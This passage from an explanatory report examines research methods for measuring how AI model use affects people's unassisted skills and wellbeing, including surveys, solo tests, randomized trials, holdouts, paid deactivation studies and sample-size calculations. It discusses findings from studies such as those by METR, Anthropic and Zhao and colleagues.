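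Some people also rate everything highly. This general positivity matters little when an investigator follows the same people over time, because a consistent tendency to rate highly cancels out, but it can seriously distort correlations between self-ratings. When Anthropic adjusted for it, the links between intentional use and both self-knowledge and relationships remained fairly clear, while the links with capability and life satisfaction weakened.

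The most serious problem with using surveys to measure unassisted capability is that people may count the assistant's ability as their own. People who described losing a skill did not rate their capability significantly lower than others did. They did score lower on relationships and self-knowledge, so they weren't simply rating everything highly. Anthropic suggests that people who can still get the work done with AI may not feel any less able. Only about 80 people described losing a skill, so the survey could have missed a small difference. But the explanation fits the wording, since none of the four statements specifies whether AI is available, and Ana could sincerely agree with all of them in June.

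Ana's rating would fall if her standards rose, and it would rise if she counted the assistant's ability as her own. Self-rated capability can therefore fall while skill improves, or stay steady while skill declines.

A better survey could ask Ana how well she could write a moderately hard query tomorrow with her usual tools, and how well she could do it with no AI. If she answers 5 and 2, she knows how much she depends on the assistant, and defenders of revealed preference have a stronger case that she chose to. If she answers 5 and 5 but can't finish a query during an outage, she didn't know she depended on it, so she didn't choose to.

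Ana's second answer is still a guess if she hasn't worked alone for months, and people guess badly about their own performance with AI. In a trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, programmers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Experience sampling can at least compare the guess with a result. *A Novel Experience Sampling Method Tool Integrating Momentary Assessments of Cognitive Biases* (Boemo, Socastro and colleagues, 2022) combined questions about emotion with a short cognitive task on the participant's phone. A prompt for Ana could ask how capable she feels and then give her two minutes to write a small query without help.

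## Testing users without the assistant

Even a small test, such as a two-minute query on Ana's phone, has an advantage over asking how capable she feels, because if she can write the query, she has the ability, whatever she believes. People can fail to notice real changes in what they know. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic with or without access to AI. Those with access did better on a test without AI immediately afterwards, but they rated their own knowledge no higher than the others did, so a survey would have missed the benefit.

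The most informative test is one users take without the assistant, because a score earned with its help combines the person's work with the assistant's. Fan reports that in a trial by Bastani and colleagues, high-school mathematics students' practice scores rose by 48% with a plain AI tutor and by 127% with one that gave hints. On the later exam without AI, the plain-tutor group did worse than students who had practiced with no AI.

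Analysts also can't easily infer unassisted ability from assisted results. In their logic-puzzle experiment, Wu and colleagues tried to predict people's speed in the final solo phase from their speed in the middle phase, when some of them could buy hints. On average, the predictions were 0.22 correct placements a minute too high for people who had bought hints and 0.15 too low for people who hadn't. If two people were equally fast in the middle phase but only one had used hints, that person would on average be about 0.37 placements a minute, or roughly 10%, slower in the final phase.

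### How to run the test

Suppose an employer wants to know how an assistant affects new analysts' ability to write queries. It gives 200 of them a test to do alone, called the baseline, and then randomly chooses half to practice with the assistant while the rest practice without it. Afterwards it takes the assistant away and tests everyone again. Fan writes K₀ for unassisted capability at the baseline and K₁ for unassisted capability after the period of use, so a person's change is ΔK = K₁ − K₀. The effect of the assistant is the difference between the two groups' average changes:

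effect = ΔK (with assistant) − ΔK (without)

If the assistant group goes from 50 to 58 and the other group goes from 50 to 66, the effect is 8 − 16 = −8 points, even though both groups improved.

The employer needs the second group partly because taking a test is itself practice. The 75 people in Wu and colleagues' experiment who never used a hint went from 2.03 correct placements a minute in the first solo phase to 3.86 in the last, a 90% improvement in about an hour. Comparing two groups that take the same tests removes this practice effect from the result, but it doesn't remove a related effect in studies that last for months. If Ana has to write a query alone every month for the researchers, the tests may preserve a skill she would otherwise have lost, and the study would then understate how much skill untested users lose. Researchers can check for this by giving some randomly chosen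 participants only the final test.

The final test should also use new problems. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), which is about learning to judge claims with AI help, gives the example of a claim that a sports drink improves the performance of people who rarely exercise, when the only trial was in trained athletes. That trial gives no good reason to accept or reject the claim. Someone who has learned to check whether a trial's participants match the people in the claim can do the same with claims about sleep or schooling, unlike someone who has only memorized the verdict on sports drinks. The paper therefore proposes a transfer test, meaning a test on topics that people did not practice, to be given months later.

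Delaying the test matters because people forget. Fan cites research showing that practice which feels harder often produces more durable learning, so an immediate test may overstate how much people learn from easier practice. Sometimes the delay changes little. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students did a programming task. Those with AI scored 89% and those without scored 69%. On a quiz straight afterwards, the AI group scored 41% and the other group 53%. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%, so the AI group had learned less during the session but did not forget it any faster.

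Testers also have to make sure that users are not using the assistant during the test. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines an online mathematics platform before and after ChatGPT's release. Students got worse at word problems, which are easy to hand to a chatbot, when they were proctored, but appeared to get better when they were not. A developer who tested users at home without supervision could therefore record rising ability while ability was falling.

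### Trials in which help lowered later scores

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized trials, each about 15 minutes long, with 1,222 American adults in total. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had a GPT-5 chatbot that already had the solution to each problem, so they could get an answer by typing one word. Then the chatbot disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems. People who had had the chatbot solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the comparison group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

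Much of that gap may have come from which participants the researchers excluded. They dropped people who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but anyone with the chatbot could reach three by copying its answers. In all, they excluded 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group and only 6 of the 191 in the chatbot group, which probably left more people who struggled with fractions in the chatbot group.

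The second trial fixed this by screening everyone with a short solo test before the practice began. The chatbot group solved 71% of the problems and the comparison group 77%, which narrowed the gap from 17 points to 6. The chatbot group skipped 10% and the comparison group 7%, a difference that could easily have been chance. In the third trial, which used reading comprehension questions, the chatbot group solved 76% and skipped 8%, while the comparison group solved 89% and skipped 1%.

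One of the three fraction problems in the final test had also appeared in the practice set. The comparison group had already worked through it by hand, which many chatbot users had not, so some of the gap may come from remembering that problem. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers, so some may have skipped problems they could have solved. Because skipped problems counted as wrong, chatbot users' extra skipping could account for up to half of the 6-point gap in the second trial.

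Liu and colleagues treat lower persistence as a harm in its own right, since people need persistence to learn. They suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so unaided work feels slower and harder than before. But people who have just lost a useful tool without warning may only be annoyed, and that could pass by the next morning. The trials can't distinguish between these explanations, because every test came immediately after people lost the chatbot.

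Shen and Tamkin's trial, which Anthropic ran, tested people on material closer to their work. It recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that handle several operations at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Some of them had an AI assistant for this, and everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant finished the features about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance, and scored 17 points lower on the quiz.

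The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The engineers without AI ran into more errors during the task and had to fix them, which Anthropic suspects is how they learned to find them. The quiz gave most weight to debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, because Anthropic expects people to spend more of their time checking code that AI has written. A quiz mostly about writing code might have produced a different gap.

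From screen recordings, the researchers sorted the assistant's users into six patterns:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Minutes on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
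| Began with questions, then handed over all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly above the 67% average for engineers without AI. The 12 in the bottom three rows averaged about 33%. This suggests that people can use an assistant and still learn as much, and that doing so adds only a few minutes. But the best result comes from only two people, and those who stopped to ask questions might have learned more anyway.

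In the final solo phase of Wu and colleagues' puzzle experiment, people who had had cheap hints were as accurate as everyone else but slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle against 92 for people who had never had hints available. *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a companion experiment with 132 people that found lower accuracy as well, but only among heavy users, those who asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles. Heavy users later placed an average of 4.15 of the six objects correctly, against 4.99 for people who had started out equally good and used no hints. Lighter users did about as well as similar people who had used none.

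### Trials in which help raised later scores

Contractor and Reyes ran their trial with 210 undergraduates at Middlebury College. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it, and about half were allowed to use AI. Immediately afterwards, all the students answered five multiple-choice questions without AI. Those who had been allowed AI for the essay scored about 6 percentage points (0.25 SD) higher than the other group, which averaged 56%.

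A week later, 204 of the students came back, probably because they earned $50 for attending both sessions but only $5 for one. Nobody had told them there would be another test. On ten new questions, the group that had been allowed AI was still 0.27 SD ahead. These are intention-to-treat effects. Only about 68% of the group allowed AI had used the ChatGPT account on their computer, so the later effect on those who did was about 0.27 divided by 0.68, or 0.40 SD.

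Contractor and Reyes attribute about 0.10 SD of the 0.25 SD immediate gain to cheating. Although proctors were in the room, about 5% of the comparison group used forbidden help on the tests, and the rate was almost 13 percentage points higher among students who had been allowed AI while studying. If students cheated in the same way a week later, the lasting gain is also smaller than it looks.

The strongest evidence that AI help can teach people comes from *Coach not crutch* (Lira, 2025), a series of experiments on cover letters that was much larger than the other trials. In the main experiment, 2,238 people rewrote a bad letter and had a short lesson on five principles of clear writing. Some then practiced on another letter with an AI tool that instantly revised it according to those principles, some practiced alone, and some did not practice. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI,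 and did so again a day later. Of the people asked to predict the result, 65% expected practice alone to teach more than practice with AI.

People who had practiced with the tool wrote better letters than those who had practiced alone, by 0.38 SD right after practice and 0.41 SD the next day. Attrition can't explain the next-day effect, since 87% of participants returned and the dropout rate was about the same in each group. In another experiment, people who practiced with AI scored 0.20 SD higher than those who received feedback on their letters from professional editors.

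The scores may be biased, because GPT-4o graded the letters on the same five principles that the practice tool used, and people who had practiced with the tool may have learned what earns a high grade. Still, its grades agreed fairly well with human raters' grades on a sample of 100 letters (a correlation of 0.70). When ordinary readers chose which of two letters was more likely to win an interview, they favored letters from the AI-practice group 54% of the time, compared with 50% for letters from people who had practiced alone. The improvement was therefore probably real, though readers found it modest, and they saw no difference between letters from people who had practiced with AI and those from people who had worked with editors.

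Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* describes an experiment in which University of Minnesota professors tested whether upper-level law students who used AI early in a project would reason worse later, when it was no longer available. Those students did better in the later stage as well, according to an interview with one of the professors in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better*.

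### Answers, effort and prior skill

These trials differ in how much of the help people could reuse. The answer to one fraction problem doesn't help with the next, but a good cover letter shows principles that also apply to the next one. Lira tested this idea in an experiment with 2,003 people. Those who saw an AI-written letter but had no chance to practice improved as much as those who practiced with the tool.

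In the companion puzzle experiment, a hint that revealed the positions of three objects did no detectable harm on average to later solo performance, so assistants may not always need to limit their help. There is weak evidence that a hint revealing only one object's position was associated with slower progress.

Most researchers favor effort as the explanation. In Liu and colleagues' second trial, the 61% of the chatbot group who said they had used it mainly to get answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group. Wu and colleagues found that people improved more if they spent a larger share of their time on each puzzle working alone before asking for help. Once the researchers accounted for this, the number of hints made no difference.

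Yet people who practiced cover letters with AI learned more than those who practiced alone, with only about a quarter as many keystrokes. Both findings make sense if effort teaches people mainly when they can find out whether they got something right. People who got a fraction wrong saw the correct solution, and the engineers learning Trio could see when their code failed. People rewriting a letter alone couldn't check whether the new version was any good, and a day later they wrote no better than people who had not practiced at all. An assistant can also give feedback while leaving the effort to the user. Fan describes a trial with 968 people in which AI evaluated participants' own attempts at empathic conversation, and the participants improved by 0.98 SD on most of the measures.

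The evidence on effort is limited because people chose how to use the help. In Liu and colleagues' study, the 12% of the chatbot group who said they had never used it solved 89% of the final fraction problems, while the comparison group, which also worked alone, solved 77%. The chatbot is unlikely to explain this gap, so these people were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The solo test at the start did not show this, perhaps because it had only three easy problems. Differences in ability or motivation could also explain why people who asked for hints did better than people who asked for answers. Fan points out that researchers have randomly assigned the kind of help people get, but not how much of the thinking they do for themselves.

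Prior skill matters in some trials and not in others. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, students with low grades gained the most at first (0.40 SD), but their gain had almost disappeared a week later (0.03 SD), while the gain for students with high grades grew. In the companion puzzle experiment, the final gap between stronger and weaker solvers was 2.56 correct placements a minute among those offered the three-object hints and 1.46 among those never given hints. Both results suggest that stronger learners get more lasting benefit from the same help. But Lira found, in a far larger sample, that people's initial writing skill made no difference to how much they gained from practicing with AI.

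### Months of use

Participants in Lira's main experiment practiced with AI for an average of less than four minutes. Liu and colleagues' participants had it for perhaps ten minutes, Wu and colleagues' for 20, and Shen and Tamkin's for 35 at most. A long delay before the test doesn't make up for such short use. Fan reports a trial by Barcaui in which 120 people studied with or without a chatbot, and the chatbot users scored 11 points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. The trial is good evidence that a difference in learning can last for weeks, but it doesn't show what another 45 days of using the chatbot would have done.

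Most of these trials also taught people something new, so a low score means they failed to learn it. Ana, by contrast, could already write a moderately hard query alone in January, and by June she had lost some of that skill. To measure this kind of loss, a trial must start with people who have the skill and run long enough for it to fade.

The colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) provides rare evidence from doctors doing their ordinary work. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their centers introduced AI. If lost skill caused the whole fall, then in about one of every 17 patients examined, the doctors were missing growths they would previously have found.

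But the study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of AI from other changes, as *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) objects. A different mix of patients could produce the same figures. Suppose doctors with unchanged skill find growths in 36.4% of older patients and 20.4% of younger ones. If half of the patients are older, the overall rate is 28.4%. If only one in eight is older, the rate is 22.4%, which accounts for the whole fall without any doctor getting worse. A shift that large would be obvious from patients' ages, but several smaller changes together might not be. Hospitals that did not introduce AI would have provided a check. If their detection rate had fallen by 2 points over the same months, AI could account for only about 4 of the 6 points in the study's fall.

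According to *Verification Learning Theory*, Rani and colleagues found that talking to an AI improved people's judgments of claims while it was there, but that their unaided accuracy on new claims fell over four weeks. This study also lacked a comparison group, so nobody can tell whether the AI caused the decline or participants had grown tired of the task.

Outages can provide an unplanned test of how users perform without the assistant. *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites a call-center study in which workers handled chats faster during outages of their AI assistant than they had before they got it. They may have learned from the assistant, but they had also spent more time in the job, which usually makes people faster.

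Only a randomized trial can rule out such explanations, and Autor and colleagues have run one that lasted three months. The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter on AI and work, reports that they randomly assigned AI access among 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms. The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, describes drafting and critiquing tasks that the lawyers would do twice, three months apart, and that raters would score without knowing who had used AI. On a final task without AI, the lawyers given access scored 0.32 SD higher than the others.

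Senior lawyers accounted for most of that gain, with an effect of 0.45 SD. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but more of them did well and more did badly than in the comparison group. Autor and colleagues suggest that AI may have taught some juniors and replaced practice for others. But dividing 133 lawyers by both seniority and access leaves an average of only about 33 people in each of the four groups, too few to be confident about such a split. The trial is still the best evidence that months of AI use at work need not reduce what people can do alone.

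Schoolchildren may fare much worse. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 students in one Chinese county over 30 months, during which about 80% of them started using AI. They compared how each student's results changed after they started using AI with how results changed over the same period among students who never used it. After six months of use, homework scores were 18% higher and time per assignment had dropped from 64 minutes to 45, but scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. About four-fifths of the AI users finished their homework so quickly, and with such good marks, that they were probably having AI do it. Exam scores fell little among users who spent as long on homework as non-users.

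The fall in exam scores is 1.4 SD, which on a bell curve would take an average student to the 8th percentile. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging a student's results over seven to nine subjects narrows the spread of scores, and that the effect within a single subject is about half as large. A fall of 0.7 SD would still take an average student to the 24th percentile. High-achieving students lost more than others, the opposite of the pattern among the lawyers.

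These students chose when to start using AI. A student who was losing interest in school might have turned to AI for that reason, and their exam scores would then have fallen anyway. Students also reported their own starting dates in June 2025, although teachers had told them to check when they registered for each app. The exams are a strength of the study because students took them in school without AI and did not have to volunteer for them.

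Programming contests show that results can change when only some people take the test. *When the Scaffold Stays On* follows 10,419 users of the practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025 and infers probable AI use from their practice records, for example when someone begins to solve more problems at the first attempt. In most of the sample, users whose records showed a stronger pattern of this kind after ChatGPT's release improved slightly more slowly. Among recent finalists in a major university contest that bans AI, those who shifted more toward the pattern had higher team scores. The qualifying rounds also ban AI, so they probably removed the people who had let it do their practice for them.

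A developer that invites its users to take a test without the assistant is likely to face a milder version of the same problem. Ana could write queries well in January and might have accepted an invitation then. By June she would have good reason to ignore one, and the average score of those who accepted would be too high.

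## Withholding the assistant at random

Whether Ana agrees to be tested depends partly on how her skill has changed, and how much she uses the assistant depends on her job, her confidence and how busy she is. If a random draw decides who has the assistant, none of these factors can affect which group she is in. People who favor random assignment argue that analysts cannot replace it by collecting more data about users and adjusting for more differences between them.

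A randomized comparison can give a different result from a comparison of heavy and light users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that randomly assigned 981 ChatGPT users to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. None of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, socializing with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use of it. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and those who used it more had consistently worse outcomes.

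Heavy use may have hurt these people, or lonelier people may have talked to the chatbot more. The trial can't settle which, because the researchers didn't randomly assign the amount of use. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a post by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab about the trial's early results, likewise describes the link with extended daily use as a correlation. It also reports that voice was associated with better wellbeing when people used it briefly and worse wellbeing when they used it for long periods each day. Fang and colleagues report no significant effect of voice in their updated results.

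Researchers can randomly choose people to go without a feature, wait for access, be encouraged to use the assistant, or, if they already use it, be paid to stop. These designs estimate different effects.

### Holding back a feature

In a feature holdout, a developer releases a new feature to almost everyone but temporarily withholds it from a small random group. Suppose the developer of Ana's assistant adds a mode that asks users to try writing a query before it shows them an answer. The developer withholds the mode from a random 5% of users until December, then asks people from both groups to write a query alone. The difference in how well the two groups do measures the effect of the new mode on people who otherwise have the same assistant.

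The developer can draw the holdout from all its users, including those who would never volunteer for a study. People also seldom miss a feature they have never seen, so their hopes for it are unlikely to affect their survey answers. But a feature holdout compares versions of an assistant, so it can't show how Ana would have done without one. Fang and colleagues' trial has the same limit, since everyone in it had a chatbot.

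### Making some people wait

When a product is new, researchers can give it to a random group now and to everyone else later. This delayed-access design, also called a waitlist trial, estimates the effect of having the product during the waiting period, among people who signed up for it. The comparison ends when the second group gets access, so measuring effects over six months means making that group wait six months.

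Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, used this design to test Flourish, an app whose chatbot suggests activities such as writing a journal or complimenting someone. They randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three American institutions to get the app for six weeks or join a waiting list. They told students with the app to use it at least twice a week, and those students used it on about three and a half days a week on average.

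By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive feelings, by 0.33 SD. They also did better over time on loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and flourishing, a broad measure that includes meaning and relationships. The researchers detected no effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety, stress or students' confidence in their academic ability.

Loneliness fell over the term both among students with the app and among those on the waiting list, so following only the app's users would have made the app look responsible for the whole fall. It would also have hidden a possible benefit, because flourishing held steady among students with the app but slipped slightly among those waiting.

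Some of the measured benefit could come from taking part in something meant to help, because the students on the waiting list had no other new activity to do. Cachia and colleagues also tested many outcomes. Most of the differences in how the groups changed only just reached significance, and none would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and a third holds shares in it, though colleagues without a stake recruited the students and collected the data. Students used Flourish, a wellbeing app, for perhaps 5 to 20 minutes a week, so the trial is weak evidence about the effects of using a general assistant for forty minutes a day.

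### Encouraging some people to use it

Researchers sometimes cannot withhold the assistant from anyone. For *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) built an assistant for an econometrics course at a Chilean university whose rules did not allow restricting access to it. Researchers can instead randomize who is encouraged to use the assistant.

Suppose emails about an assistant raise the share of students who use it from 50% to 60%, and the average mark of everyone who was sent them rises by one point. If the emails affect marks only by getting people to use the assistant, the whole gain must come from the one student in ten they persuaded, whose marks must have risen by about ten points on average. This estimate applies only to people who use the assistant only when encouraged, so it does not measure the effect on someone like Ana, who would use it anyway.

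Before the midterm exam, Gallegos sent three such emails to 101 students and none to 202 others. The emails raised the share who had used the assistant from 51% to about 62%. Students who got the emails scored 0.05 SD higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dividing that difference by the 11-point rise in use gives an estimated effect of 0.47 SD for each student persuaded to use the assistant, but the division also magnifies the uncertainty, so the plausible range is roughly −1.6 to +2.5 SD. The trial therefore gives good evidence that the emails did little for the class as a whole, but almost no evidence about how the assistant affects students who use it.

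A second trial before the final exam tested advice on how to use the assistant. Gallegos randomly chose about half of 289 students to get emails that recommended working step by step, generating practice questions and checking answers. The emailed students' final exam marks were 0.22 SD higher, and the share who passed rose from 65% to about 77%. Among business students, whose exam had separate sections, the gain came from the open-response questions, and multiple-choice marks showed no detectable change.

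This result fills part of a gap that Fan identified in the studies of skill, where people chose for themselves how much thinking to do. Here a randomly selected group of students got advice to use the assistant like a tutor, and they were more likely than the others to report doing so. But good study advice might raise marks without any AI, so the gain can be attributed only to the emails as a whole.

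Most of the control group also used AI. About 35% of the students who were not meant to get the advice said they had seen it, roughly half of them through classmates, and 95% used at least one general AI tool, such as ChatGPT, for studying. The trials therefore can't show how much econometrics these students would have learned without AI.

### Paying users to stop

So many people already use AI assistants that researchers who want a comparison without AI increasingly have to ask users to give it up. A deactivation experiment randomly assigns existing users to stop for a time. Dora Zhao, lead author of one such experiment, told Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, that many earlier experiments had studied people starting to use AI, and that her team wanted to know about sustained use.

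Between May and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues ran a trial in which 625 American ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The comparison group stopped for a day to make the study's purpose harder to guess and to keep dropout similar between the groups. A browser extension blocked AI sites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. Someone who used another company's assistant on a phone would probably have gone undetected unless they admitted it.

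Participants filled in five surveys, including one at the start, and eleven short daily questionnaires about their mood, work and company. The two-week group changed as follows, relative to the one-day group:

| Outcome | During the two weeks | Two weeks after they ended |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 SD | −0.16 SD |
| Feeling competent | No significant change | +0.18 SD |
| Feeling autonomous | No significant change | +0.18 SD |
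| Emotional state | No significant change | No significant change |
| Sense of social support | +0.10 SD | Not reported |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 SD | Not reported |

In the daily questionnaires, the gap between the two groups' numbers of social interactions widened as the days passed, as one would expect if people were gradually finding others to ask for help or spend time with. Time spent working did not change significantly. In written answers, 42% of the two-week group described better social interactions, about the same share described little or no change, and 9% thought their interactions had become worse or mixed.

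Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in their past conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. An assistant may therefore affect someone's social life even if they use it only to find recipes and draft emails. The effect on loneliness was larger among people who had held their accounts longer, but it was unrelated to how many minutes a day they normally spent with AI. Session length would not have helped a developer identify the people who benefited most from stopping.

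The lower loneliness at the follow-up is harder to explain, because people were free to use AI again by then. Participants in the two-week group said they were using it less than the others, but the usage records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference between the groups. New habits, such as asking a colleague first, might have lasted even after people's AI use recovered. The apparent growth from 0.10 to 0.16 SD could easily be due to chance.

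The delayed rise in feeling competent is the most interesting result for a study of capability. Perhaps two weeks of managing alone gave people confidence that they appreciated only once they had the assistant back. But Zhao and colleagues measured how competent people felt and did not test what they could do.

Even with a test, a two-week deactivation would measure how much skill people regain in two weeks, rather than how much they lost by using the assistant. Ana scored 40 in June and would have scored 65 if she had never used the assistant. If she gives it up for two weeks and practices, she might climb to 45. A trial of people like her would show an effect of 5 points, which would not include the 25 points lost since January. If a skill takes months to recover, the trial could show no effect at all.

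The trial also included only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users and found 2,895 who were. After applying the other entry requirements, such as at least 15 minutes of use a day and Chrome as the main browser, they invited 1,250 people, and half of those ended up in the trial. In the earlier example, Ana would have gone without her assistant for $50 a month in January, so $40 a week would have been enough. By June she needed $300 a month, or about $70 a week, and would have turned the offer down. Recruiting this way can therefore exclude people because they have become dependent on AI.

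Including a one-day group did not prevent uneven dropout. In the two-week group 86% finished the main trial, compared with 74% in the one-day group, perhaps because the bonus for stopping was $80 for two weeks and only $5.71 for one day. The researchers got similar estimates when they gave more weight to participants who resembled the dropouts. But the loneliness result was barely statistically significant, so even a modest difference between the people who left and those who stayed could change whether it was significant.

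### How many people a trial needs

Small effects need big trials. Suppose researchers compare two equal groups on one final score and want an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of *d* standard deviations. The number of people they need in each group, or arm, is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 is the number of standard errors from zero at which a result counts as significant at the usual 5% level. The 0.84 is the extra distance that gives the trial an 80% chance of a significant result, and the 2 allows for chance error in both groups' averages. Because the effect is squared, halving it quadruples the sample needed.

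Detecting an effect of 0.30 SD takes about 175 people per arm, and detecting an effect of 0.10 SD takes about 1,570. If 40% of the holdout group use a rival assistant that affects them in the same way, the 0.10 SD difference between the groups shrinks to 0.06 SD, and each arm needs about 4,360 people. If only 28% of people answer the follow-up, as in Anthropic's September survey, the researchers must invite about 15,600 per arm. This assumes that the people who answer are like the people who don't.

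Contamination on the scale Gallegos found would make the measured effect too small to detect in practice. If 95% of the holdout used an equally effective rival, a 0.10 SD effect would appear as 0.005 SD, and each arm would need about 628,000 people. A company that withholds only its own assistant from users with several alternatives measures the difference between its assistant and those alternatives.

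Better measurement can reduce the sample needed. If people's starting scores correlate 0.7 with their final scores, adjusting for the starting scores removes about half of the variance and reduces the sample needed from 1,570 per arm to about 800. Zhao and colleagues compared people with their own starting levels over several surveys, which is how a trial of 625 people could detect an effect of 0.10 SD. Dolan points out that they had planned the trial to detect 0.30 SD. Judging from the precision they achieved, a trial like theirs would detect a true effect of 0.10 SD only about 60% of the time. Significant results from trials with such a low chance of detection tend to be inflated by chance, so the real effect on loneliness may be somewhat smaller.

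The formula also helps interpret null results. Fang and colleagues had about 327 people in each of their text and voice conditions. With a simple comparison of final scores, a trial of that size can reliably detect differences as small as about 0.22 SD between any two conditions. The lack of significant effects is therefore good evidence against large differences between text and voice, but the trial could easily have missed one the size of Zhao and colleagues' effect on loneliness.

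Harm to a minority of users is even harder to detect. If an assistant makes one user in ten lonelier by 0.50 SD and does not affect the rest, the average effect is 0.05 SD, and a trial needs about 6,280 people per arm to detect it. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab found that emotionally expressive use of ChatGPT was concentrated in a small group, and warned that averages might hide its effects. Analyzing many subgroups separately is also risky, because some will show large effects by chance. Li and colleagues caution that such analyses are unreliable unless they are well designed. It is safest to name the group of interest in advance and recruit enough of its members.

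At Zhao and colleagues' rates, a two-week trial with 1,570 people per arm would cost up to about $204,000 in payments to participants. Paying each person in one arm $40 a week to stay off AI for six months would cost about $1.6 million, excluding payments for surveys, and few people would agree to six months at the two-week trial's weekly rate. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could run a feature holdout of almost any size for far less, which is one reason the best-powered studies are likely to come from the companies with the most at stake in the results.

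### Programmers who would not give up AI

METR's early-2025 trial of experienced programmers shows why researchers withheld AI, and its follow-up shows why doing so is becoming difficult. According to *IACDM* (2026), a paper on methods for AI-assisted programming, METR recruited 16 open-source developers to complete 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards thought it had made them 20% faster, but it had actually made them 19% slower.

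METR randomized tasks instead of people. Developers listed the tasks they meant to do, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. Because each developer served as their own comparison, METR could estimate AI's effect on speed with only 16 people, although the plausible range for the slowdown was still wide, from 2% to 39%. This design can measure speed on a given task, but it could not have detected a gradual loss of skill, because each developer brought the same skills to both conditions.

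AI no longer appears to slow developers down. METR began a second study in August 2025 with newer tools, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the researchers don't trust its results. AI appeared to cut the time developers needed by 18% for ten of the original participants and by 4% for 47 new recruits. Both estimates were compatible with no effect, but the researchers think the true speed-up was probably larger, because the developers and tasks that AI helped most were missing from the study.

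Some developers declined to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Among those who took part, METR found that 30% to 50% held back some tasks they did not want to risk doing by hand. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Another completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more developers to decline.

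This kind of refusal hides some of AI's benefits in a productivity study. In a study of unassisted capability, it could hide harm, since the programmers whose skills had faded most would have the strongest reason to stay away. A study of lasting skill must also randomize people rather than tasks, which would lead to more refusals because everyone in the group without AI would have to give it up for everything.

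Higher pay would help, but perhaps not enough. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the answers varied widely and partly because employers, not workers, capture the value of AI tools at work. METR suggests that a future survey actually take away some respondents' access for a month. If researchers chose those respondents at random, the survey could also serve as a deactivation experiment, and each person's stated price could help show which kinds of users the results left out.

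METR has since piloted a way round the refusals. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave everyone the same task, making a model-training script run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone had an assistant, and no one could pick an easier task. But the study measures assisted capability and compares two assistants, so it can't show whether either group would be better or worse at the work alone.

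### Is it fair to withhold a useful tool?

The obvious objection to a holdout is that it denies people something that may help them. A student who waits six weeks for a good tutor loses six weeks of help, and an employee without the assistant may look slow beside colleagues who have it. The loss can be worse for someone with a disability who relies on AI to read or write, or for someone who turns to it when distressed because they have nobody else to ask.

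Medical researchers answer the same objection with the principle of equipoise, which holds that assigning treatments at random is acceptable when experts don't know which group will do better. That condition often holds for the lasting effects of assistants. In the trials of skill, AI help lowered some groups' later scores and raised others', so people in the holdout could end up more skilled than people who kept the assistant. But an assistant plainly saves some people time in the short term, and they would lose that time by giving it up, whatever happened to their skill.

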